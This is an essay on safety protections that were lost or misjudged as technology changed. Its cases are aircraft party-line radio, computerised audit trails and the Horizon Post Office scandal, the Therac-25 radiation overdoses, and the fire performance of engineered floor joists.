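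The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft. Boeing says pilots can always override it with the column. Pulling back still does not switch MCAS off, but it should once again be enough to keep the nose up.

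### Overheard radio traffic

Pilots near an airport share a voice frequency with the controller and one another, so they overhear messages meant for other aircraft. They can learn of turbulence ahead or of another aircraft still on the runway. Researchers call this party-line information. It is a by-product of the shared frequency.

Text messages, known as datalink, go only to the aircraft concerned. They relieve crowded frequencies and reduce mishearing, and pilots can load a clearance into the flight computer by pressing one button. The case for them was strong because problems in passing on information appeared in more than 70 percent of the reports a US incident database received over five years.

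While pilots still shared radio channels, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what information pilots would lose without them. Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Informational Elements*, began with airline crews. A later survey added commuter, private and military pilots, who rated each kind of overheard information from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff (1995), in *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications*, report that 42 percent of the ratings were 5 and 28 percent were 4. Critical ratings made up more than 40 percent of the total for approach and landing, but less than 30 percent for cruise.

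The team then tested whether crews used the information. Seven airline crews flew a full simulator while hearing scripted background radio calls, which included nine events that should have mattered to them. Observers used recordings, control positions and the flight path to judge whether each crew noticed each event and whether it acted. For three of the events, they scored only six crews.

| Overheard event | Crews that missed it | Noticed, no action | Acted |
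|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear on final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Longer delays for aircraft holding below | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Turbulence ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Aircraft failing to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Aircraft still on the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Crossing traffic during the climb | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller forgetting to turn the crew's aircraft | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Light aircraft heading for the holding area | 5 | 2 | 0 |
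| Aircraft crossing the runway before take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Crews noticed the event in 45 of the 60 scored cases. They acted in 17 of the 20 cases about weather or delays, but in only 2 of the 40 about other aircraft.

Hansman and colleagues suggest that pilots were reluctant to assume a controller had made a mistake based on an overheard message. Many became more watchful instead, which an observer would score as no action. The simulator also lacked a traffic display, which might have confirmed what they had heard.

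The runway-crossing result is more worrying. Most pilots in the survey had rated that information critical, yet every scored crew missed it because they were busy preparing to take off. Seven crews are too few for precise estimates, but the gap suggests that surveys of what people rely on can overstate how well a by-product protects them. It also weakens the case for keeping voice radio solely so that crews can overhear such information. Hansman and colleagues advised caution in introducing datalink near airports, and saw datalink as a chance to present the same information more reliably, for example on a cockpit display.

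Such a display helps only the aircraft that carry it. When an equipped aircraft switches to text, everyone else on the frequency stops hearing its messages, including pilots who have no datalink and had no say in the change. Controllers now send many departure clearances and cruise instructions as text, but they still use voice to direct most traffic close to airports, where the surveyed pilots most valued overhearing radio exchanges.

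## Paper ledgers and computer records, 1960s to 2026

An audit trail is a chain of records that lets someone trace a transaction from its original document to the totals in the accounts, or back again. Offices that kept their books by hand produced one as they worked, because each clerk needed a written record from the previous clerk. A computer could do all the clerks' steps at once and keep only the result. If the steps weren't recorded at the time, people couldn't create the trail later when they needed it to settle a disagreement about money.

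### One sale on paper and on disk

Suppose a wholesaler sells 40 lamps at $5 each to a shop that already owes it $300. In a paper office, the sale goes through five steps.

1. An order clerk writes invoice 812 for $200. This is the voucher, the document that supports the later entries.
2. A bookkeeper copies it into the sales journal, which lists sales in date order, and notes the invoice number.
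3. A ledger clerk turns to the shop's page in the customer ledger, adds $200, writes the journal page beside it and raises the balance to $500.
4. A stock clerk subtracts 40 lamps from the stock card, leaving 60 of the original 100.
5. At the end of the month the bookkeeper adds up the journal and enters the total in the general ledger.

The IBM 305 RAMAC, introduced in 1956, was the first commercial computer with a disk drive. IBM asked Price Waterhouse to study its effect on bookkeeping, and the resulting booklet, *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, follows a customer's order through the machine. A clerk punches the order onto a card. The computer copies the customer's record and the stock record from the disk and checks the stock and the credit limit. It then prints an invoice, the only readable record it has to produce, and writes the new figures over the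 old ones.

| Figure | In the paper office | On the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps in stock | 100, less 40 on invoice 812, leaves 60 | 60 |
| The shop's debt | $300, plus $200 from journal page 31, makes $500 | $500 |
| Sales this month | Each sale on its own line, then a total | A running total |

Suppose the shop's balance is $700, but the shop says it owes $500. The wholesaler may have charged invoice 812 twice or failed to record a $200 payment. A clerk with a paper ledger can find out which by reading down the page, but on the disk both mistakes leave the same number. The punched cards may still exist, but the RAMAC accepted them in any order, so they could be as hard to find as the original documents.

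Overwriting old balances made sense at the time because the disk held only five million characters and the printer was much slower than the processor. Keeping every balance would have used up the space and speed that customers were paying for. Careful companies still printed balances periodically and kept a file of unpaid invoices outside the machine.

Price Waterhouse also pointed out that the computer weakened the division of duties. In a paper office, the stock clerk's figures are a check on the ledger clerk's, and one dishonest employee cannot easily change both. The RAMAC updated both sets of figures in one operation. The firm's answer was to have different people authorize transactions, run the machine and review the results.

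### How much of the trail was accidental

Bookkeepers recorded all this detail deliberately. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into two accounts in equal amounts. Here, the clerk adds $200 to what customers owe and $200 to sales. If the clerk enters only one side, the totals disagree, and the method was partly meant to catch such mistakes. An IBM manual, *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963), lists a satisfactory audit trail among the aims of accounting controls, although by then people using computers already had to plan for the trail.

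Matching debit and credit totals catch only some errors. If a clerk enters invoice 812, for $200, twice in full, both totals rise by an extra $200 and still agree. To find the mistake, someone has to see two entries with the same invoice number. A computer can keep the totals in balance without keeping the individual entries.

So the trail was only partly accidental. Bookkeepers meant to record transactions and to be able to check them. They did not set out to make the record hard to alter unnoticed, or to spread it among several people. That happened because ink is hard to erase and one clerk could not do all the work. Switching to computers saved time and storage but removed these accidental protections. Documented harm from this loss is harder to find, since both scandals described below also involved people who deliberately hid the truth.

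### Rules for computer records

In 1964, before any famous disaster with computer records, the US Internal Revenue Service issued *Rev. Proc. 64-12*, a set of guidelines for businesses with computerized accounts. The guidelines warned that it might be impossible to trace a transaction unless the system's designers had provided for an audit trail. Businesses had to be able to trace any transaction back to its source or forward to a final total. They also had to write out a general ledger with references to its sources, keep the invoices, tapes and printouts, and document their programs, including the dates of important changes.

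Like the gas odorization rule, the guidelines left the method largely open. A company did not have to print each transaction as it happened if its system could reconstruct the transaction later. The wholesaler could go on overwriting the shop's balance as long as it kept a dated list of sales and payments from which the balance could be recalculated. The agency accepted that this might make systems more complex and expensive, but thought the cost could be negligible compared with the cost of being unable to support a tax return. It replaced the guidelines several times as technology changed, first with the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-19* (1986), and kept the duty each time.

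Auditors had to change their methods too. At first many audited "around" the computer by comparing the input documents with the printouts and ignoring the processing in between. In a thesis on computers in tax administration, Spece expected government auditors to move to auditing "through" the computer as the audit trail disappeared into it. For example, an auditor might enter an order that exceeds a customer's credit limit and check whether the program flags it. By 1965 the subject was established enough that *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems*, a guide from Haskins & Sells, another large accounting firm, gave the audit trail its own chapter.

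Such a test reveals how the program treats the test data. It cannot establish that the customers already on file exist.

### Equity Funding and the 1977 Act

Equity Funding Corporation of America, based in Los Angeles, sold life insurance together with mutual funds. In the 1960s its managers made entries in the books for income that did not exist. Around 1970 they began inventing customers as well. The company sold many of its policies to other insurers, which paid cash upfront for most of the premiums in later years. A fictitious policy brought in money immediately, but a year later the company owed the other insurer premiums that no customer had paid, and it had to invent more policies to cover them.

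Employees created the policies on a computer and gave them a special code, Department 99, so the billing program would not bill people who did not exist. When auditors asked for the paper files behind a sample of policies, employees stayed late to forge them. An auditor could trace the company's total to a computer record, and the record to a signed application, and find no discrepancy.

The fraud came out in March 1973, after a former employee, Ronald Secrist, told the Wall Street analyst Ray Dirks about it. Well over half of the company's roughly 97,000 life insurance policies were fictitious.

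It was only partly a computer fraud, although newspapers called it one. The first false entries did not require a computer, but inventing tens of thousands of policyholders by hand would have been very laborious. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants concluded in 1975 that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. Auditors could have written to the policyholders or looked for their premiums in bank records.

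Letters and bank records would have exposed the fraud because Equity Funding did not control them. An independent record is evidence of what a system did that the system's own software cannot alter without detection. Election specialists later developed this idea for voting machines as "software independence". The tax authority's guidelines required a complete trail but not an independent one, so a company willing to forge invoices could have met them.

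Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, mainly because of bribery. After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable payments, and many had hidden them with false entries, so the act regulates bookkeeping as well as bribes. Companies with securities registered in the United States must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately, fairly and in reasonable detail. They must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that managers have authorized each transaction and that someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals. The law applies equally to paper and computer records.

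Equity Funding would have found it hardest to meet the duty to compare its books with real assets. But the company's managers directed the fraud, and the Act leaves the controls to managers. The Act lets prosecutors punish false records without proving a bribe, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find those records.

### Section 69 and its repeal

England began with a strict rule about computer records in court. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could not use a computer record as evidence of the facts in it unless they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. They also had to show there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate.

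In practice the requirement was often easy to meet. A signed certificate was usually enough, and in 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective familiar with a shop's tills to vouch for them. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that section 69 did not address the main causes of error, such as data-entry mistakes, and that people who relied on someone else's computer could not certify it. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. Computer Weekly reported that the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, had supported the change.

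Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Once a defendant raises a real doubt, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. The presumption comes from older cases about mechanical devices, including one about traffic lights. It suits those devices better than software, because passers-by usually notice a broken traffic light, but a program can fail for a few users while working for thousands of others.

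### Horizon

Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began installing a computer system called Horizon in their branches. The supplier was ICL, a Fujitsu subsidiary that later took Fujitsu's name. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. If the till and safe held less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

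A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland illustrates how Horizon could create a shortfall. In October 2015 the branch entered a delivery of £8,000, and the system recorded it four times. The false shortfall was

4 × £8,000 − £8,000 = £24,000.

The branch knew how much cash had arrived, so it could identify the duplicate. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates over about five years. Other faults altered a balance without any event that a subpostmaster could connect to the change.

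Horizon kept a detailed log of transactions, but Fujitsu held it, and branches could see only limited reports. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract included only a fixed number each year. From 2005 subpostmasters could no longer set a disputed sum aside in a separate account, and they had to accept Horizon's figure before they could start the next trading period. Some declared cash they did not have in order to stay open, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

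Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that subpostmasters could neither locate the faults nor rebut the presumption. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. Weeks before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had produced wrong balances at about 60 branches. The meeting note records a concern that news of the fault could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Misra's lawyers did not learn of it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

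The same note includes the option of correcting the branches' figures remotely, with a warning that this could raise questions about tampering. Yet in 2015 the Post Office was still saying publicly that nobody could edit or remove a transaction once Horizon had recorded it. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, had advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of.

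#### The judgment and the inquiry

A group of 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, in the High Court, rejected the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable and ruled that its faults had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. He found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and that the version that replaced it in 2010 was better but still had significant faults. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that in the original system an inserted transaction could look as if the subpostmaster had made it.

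According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, though some outlets use the same figure for prosecutions. There were only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon's first use in 1996. The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Either better detection of theft or a faulty system could have caused an increase, and the Post Office had good reason to find out which.

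The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, an unusual step.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chaired the public inquiry. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, covers the scandal's effects on the victims and their compensation. He found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also concluded that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate.

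Section 69 probably would not have prevented this. After its repeal, Fujitsu employees still said in their witness statements that the computer had been operating properly, which was very similar to the assurance the section had required. Under the old law, courts might well have accepted the same statements as proof. The rule would have let defence lawyers question those witnesses earlier, but the lawyers would still have needed the fault reports and the records of remote access.

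### Reform of the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. A year later Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). By March she had narrowed the proposal. It would abolish the presumption, and courts would accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable.

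The justice minister Baroness Levitt opposed this in the House of Lords on 10 March (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). She said that about 90 percent of criminal cases involve prosecution evidence from computers, most of it uncontroversial. Levitt, a former defence lawyer, expected other defence lawyers to challenge the reliability of this evidence whenever it helped their clients. In a rape case that depended on social media messages, prosecutors might then need a statement about the platform's systems from a foreign company that British police cannot compel to provide it.

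Earlier in the debate Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had cited France and Germany as examples, drawing on a letter from the minister. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must pass formal tests, yet criminal justice has continued in both countries. The minister said the comparisons needed more work. They suggest that a stricter rule can work, but how much those countries spend on it and how often their courts exclude evidence would matter for England.

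Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a defendant could show that a system was wrong without access to it. Levitt answered that the burden of proof would solve this, since the prosecution must prove the system reliable once a defendant raises a real issue. That answer is weak for the Horizon cases, where subpostmasters could not raise the issue effectively because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

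Her alternative addresses the problem more directly. She promised the government would ask the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require fuller disclosure when computer evidence could decide an issue in a case. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. This disclosure could have helped Misra if it had covered known faults and remote access as well as the branch's own transactions.

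The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had not added the safeguard when it made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which leave the existing provisions on disclosure and hearsay unchanged. Most of those rules took effect on 5 October 2026. The presumption therefore still applied in late 2026, more than six years after the High Court's judgment on Horizon. The Post Office was then opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks. The convicted subpostmaster in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

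## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1976 to 1987

The Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had trusted the machine's software, much as the Post Office later defended Horizon as reliable while holding evidence of faults. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had at least one of the same software faults but injured nobody, because it had hardware interlocks, which physically prevent an unsafe state.

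### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For tumours near the surface, it aimed the electrons at the patient. For deeper tumours, it fired them at a target, which gave off X-rays.

A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity. In X-ray mode, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed about 100 times as much electron current. If the machine produced that current with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient. The turntable also had a third position, in which a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

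Any machine with both modes has this hazard, and manufacturers traditionally guarded against it with electromechanical interlocks. AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an older machine that already worked without one. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the computer only made the Therac-20 more convenient to use. Independent circuits still monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine.

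### What AECL removed

AECL built a prototype of the Therac-25 in 1976 and had a commercial version ready in late 1982. The design folded the path of the electrons back on itself, which made the machine smaller and cheaper to produce. AECL also designed it for computer control from the start. The software positioned the turntable and checked that it was in the right place, so AECL decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks from earlier machines.

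One programmer wrote the software over several years. It evolved from code begun in 1972 for the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays. For electron mode, AECL reused routines from the Therac-20.

In March 1983 AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing and use in the field had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any remaining errors. They included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by hardware. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

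The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not examine the design closely either. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003) explains that AECL avoided the more rigorous approval process by declaring the machine equivalent to products already on the market. About 94 percent of medical devices took this route in 1984. AECL based this claim partly on the software's descent from code already in use, although that code now had to replace the missing interlocks.

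### Six overdoses

Clinics installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, though the same dose to a small area is less often fatal.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, possibly twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
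| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery; survived with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a later test | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
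| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

Three deaths therefore followed from the overdoses, although the last patient's cancer makes it hard to say how much sooner he died.

The doses are estimates because the machine's radiation sensors saturated in the concentrated beam and gave a low reading. After the first Tyler overdose, the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, along with the message "Malfunction 54". An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low.

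The Tyler operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Her instructors had told her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she learned something was wrong only when the patient pounded on the door.

AECL repeatedly ruled out its own machine as the cause of accidents. When the physicist at Marietta asked whether the Therac-25 could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty turntable switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switches anyway and told clinics that the machine's safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

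That number itself caused harm. In *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), the Yakima clinic's physicist, David Judd, said that AECL's letter led the staff to conclude that the machine could not have caused their first patient's burn. They investigated her heating pad instead.

### The eight-second fault

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, took the machine out of service after the second accident there. He and the operator retyped the prescription at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54, and found that it depended on how fast she edited. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error until Hager told them to type faster.

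The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. It worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, filled in the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software recorded that data entry was complete.
2. One task looked up the settings for an X-ray beam and began setting the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
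3. The operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds were over. The first task looked for edits only during the delay for the first magnet, so it missed the change.
4. Another task did read the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed an electron treatment with "verified" settings. When the operator turned on the beam, it still had its X-ray settings.

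No part of the software checked whether the beam setting matched the turntable's position. Some operators had earlier complained about retyping treatment details, so to save time AECL let them copy the details by pressing the return key. A practised operator could then correct a mistake and move through the rest of the screen in seconds.

AECL first responded with a letter telling clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers.

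### The counter that returned to zero

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine waited for an operator to finish setting up a treatment, it ran a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter. Another task checked the position of the turntable only if the counter was not zero.

The counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. On the 256th pass,

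255 + 1 = 256, which one byte stores as 0.

The software therefore skipped the check once in every 256 passes. At Yakima, the operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. He gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, just as the counter reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path.

AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. Rose attributes the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident to the same fault. The injuries were similar, and an FDA official thought the fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident, but Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can determine which software errors caused the first three accidents.

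### Blown fuses in Chicago

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, heard about the Tyler fault and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. At first he could not reproduce it. But he had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then stopped for months.

Borger worked out that beginners made more typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of edits blew the fuses, and he traced the problem to the software fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

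The interlocks were deliberate protections, but they also unintentionally hid software faults by preventing the injuries that would have revealed them. The Therac-20's clean record then made its software look safe enough to use without interlocks.

A simple calculation shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose a fault sets up a dangerous beam once in every 5,000 treatments, and the interlocks stop all but one in 1,000 of those beams. Over 100,000 treatments, the expected number of injuries is

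100,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.02.

There is about a 98 percent chance of no injuries at all, so the injury record looks almost the same as it would with perfect software. Without the interlocks, the expected number is

100,000 × 1/5,000 = 20.

The best evidence of the fault in the first case is the 20 or so beams that the interlocks stopped. The Chicago centre had seen this kind of evidence, as blown fuses, for as long as it had owned the machine, but nobody connected the fuses with the software until Borger's investigation.

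It is less certain how much the clean record influenced AECL. Huff writes that the 1983 analysts assumed the software had no design problems because earlier versions had run for years without detectable errors. AECL's stated assumption about use in the field and its claim that the machine was equivalent to earlier ones both support this. But AECL was already designing the Therac-25 in the mid-1970s, when the record was shorter, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. The record probably reassured people about the missing interlocks more than it prompted AECL to leave them out.

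### Was it just bad engineering?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that the Therac-25 was simply a badly engineered machine. AECL produced very little software documentation and did too little testing of the program's individual parts. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company failed to follow up on early reports of injuries. A competent team could have avoided both known faults, and better investigation might have prevented the later accidents.

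Both machines had the editing fault, so the difference in hardware, rather than bad software, explains why only one of them killed people. Better programming would have reduced the danger, but Leveson and Turner argue that nearly all complex software will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so fixing errors one by one does not make a machine safe.

The objection is right about classification. The interlocks were standard safety equipment, so their removal fails the first test for an accidental safety property. An interlock is supposed to prevent an unsafe state whatever causes it, so calling protection against software faults a by-product would stretch the definition, even though the interlocks came from machines that had no software. The Therac-25 is better understood as a case of a deliberate safeguard with a harmful accidental side effect, which was that the safeguard came to look unnecessary.

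Even a careful team can wrongly conclude that a machine has no fault if it counts only injuries, because a safeguard may be preventing the fault from causing any. To avoid this mistake, the team has to record how often the safeguard acts and find out why.

### Putting the hardware back

A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent turntable sensor in September 1985. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent position interlock that November, but AECL did not install one. The interlock would probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, fourteen months later, because that accident happened when the beam came on with the turntable in the mirror position.

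In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. AECL's final plan, its fifth revision, therefore combined software corrections with new hardware:

- A separate circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
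- A sensor called a potentiometer showed operators the exact position of the turntable, independently of the switches.
- Interlocks blocked the beam in the mirror position or between positions, and checked that the target and filter were in place for X-rays.

Operators also had to re-enter all the settings after a dose fault. A later safety review led AECL to plan further interlocks for beam spreading and energy selection, because inspectors could not be highly confident in that part of the code.

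GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, accurately attributes the recall to two software defects but omits the design decision that made them deadly.

Huff reports no further accidents after the refit. This is encouraging, but there were only eleven machines, and hospitals reported few device problems to the government. In 1990 a new law required health-care facilities to report incidents to manufacturers and the FDA. The FDA also extended its guidelines to cover software.

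#### Thirty years later

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) reviewed which lessons had lasted and found clear progress in one area, logging. Limited memory restricted what the Therac-25 could record about its own operation, whereas detailed logs are now common. The new difficulty is finding signs of danger in so much data.

She saw much less progress elsewhere. Engineers still replaced hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons, and where the hardware remained, software often controlled it. She wrote this about a year before the first crash involving Boeing's MCAS. Companies also still assumed that software with a good record would be safe in a new system, and some government standards encouraged this assumption.

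Leveson thinks most standards for safety-critical software are wrong to concentrate on whether programmers have correctly implemented the requirements, because most accidents involving software come from flaws in the requirements themselves. The Therac-25 was unusual because its known faults were coding errors. She also opposes standards that prescribe particular techniques, because those soon become outdated.

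Her strongest criticism is of invented probabilities. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, somebody had used a risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. These cases show that a tiny calculated risk is poor evidence of safety when the analysts have left out the software. They cannot show how often such assessments are right, because she was looking only at accidents.

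As an alternative she cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify through observation, measurement or testing, and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963, and lost none from the programme in the following 54 years. The rule on evidence was only one part of SUBSAFE, so it cannot explain the whole record, but the record is evidence against some engineers' claim that they cannot make safety decisions without such probabilities.

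## Solid timber floors and engine noise, 1980s to 2025

Builders used thick timber joists, the parallel beams under a floor, to carry people and furniture. The thickness also made the joists slow to burn through, which gave firefighters more time to work above a fire. This protection was a by-product, unlike the Therac-25's interlocks. American codes generally did not require the floors of ordinary houses to survive a fire for any set time.

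From the 1980s, builders increasingly switched to engineered joists, which are cheaper and perform better in normal use. By 2005, 46 percent of floors in new American single-family homes used wooden I-joists, 15 percent used trusses, and only 39 percent still used solid lumber, according to home builders' association figures cited in Kerber's *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics*.

### Less wood, and a thin web

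When a load bends a joist, it squeezes the top edge and stretches the bottom edge but puts little of this stress on the wood halfway down. An I-joist therefore has solid strips of lumber, called chords, at the top and bottom, and a thin upright sheet, called the web, that holds them apart.

The stiffness a joist gets from its shape depends on its second moment of area, I. For a rectangle of width b and depth d, I = bd³/12. A solid "2-by-10" joist that the American safety-testing company UL measured was 1.5 inches wide and 9.125 inches deep, so

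I = 1.5 × 9.125³ ÷ 12 ≈ 95 in⁴.

UL's I-joist was 11.875 inches deep, with chords 2.5 inches wide and 1.5 inches deep and a web 3/8 inch thick. Subtracting the empty space beside the web gives

I = (2.5 × 11.875³ − 2.125 × 8.875³) ÷ 12 ≈ 225 in⁴.

The I-joist is more than twice as stiff as a solid joist made of equally stiff material, and it uses about a fifth less wood. Builders can also place I-joists farther apart. At the spacings UL used in 2008, 24 inches for I-joists and 16 inches for solid joists, the I-joist floor contains about half as much joist wood.

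The web is the I-joist's weak point in a fire because flames reach it from both sides and it is only a quarter as thick as the solid joist. If the fire chars every exposed face to a depth of 3/16 inch, the solid joist keeps about 70 percent of its stiffness, but the I-joist loses its entire web. Its chords then bend separately, and even if they were undamaged, they would have less than 1 percent of the I-joist's original stiffness.

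### How long the floors lasted

*Fire Service Collapse Hazard Floor Furnace Experiments* (Kerber, Samuels and colleagues, 2012) reports several series of UL tests in which a furnace heated floors from below on a standard temperature curve. In some tests, the researchers loaded the floor lightly, with 40 pounds per square foot along two edges to represent furniture and two 300-pound dummies near the centre to represent firefighters. In others, they loaded the whole floor to its design limit.

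Canada's National Research Council instead burned a foam sofa and stacks of wood in the basement of a full-size test house. *A Literature Review of the Fire Performance of Floor Assemblies* (Bwalya, Su and Bénichou, 2022) summarizes the results. The floor above the fire carried 97 kilograms per square metre (about 20 pounds per square foot), half the Canadian design figure. The times below are for fires with the basement door open.

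| Floor | UL furnace, light load (min:sec) | UL furnace, full load | Canadian house fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid 2-by-10 | 18:45 | 7:04 | 12:20 |
| Wooden I-joist | 6:03 | 2:20 | 6:20 to 8:10 |
| Wooden truss with metal plates | 13:20 | – | 7:49 |
| Wooden truss with metal web | 5:30 | – | 5:25 |
| Steel joist | – | – | 7:42 |
| Solid 2-by-10 above half-inch gypsum board | 44:45 | – | 22:00 |
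| I-joist above half-inch gypsum board | 26:45 | – | 20:47 |

Unprotected solid joists outlasted every engineered type in both laboratories' tests, but the size of the advantage is less certain. UL's lightly loaded solid floor had a deck of wooden boards, whereas the I-joist floor had strand board and carpet, so the floors differed in more than their joists. Load also greatly affected how long floors lasted in the furnace. The seven-minute result for solid joists under full load is consistent with five earlier full-load tests, which ended between 5 minutes 30 seconds and 7 minutes 30 seconds.

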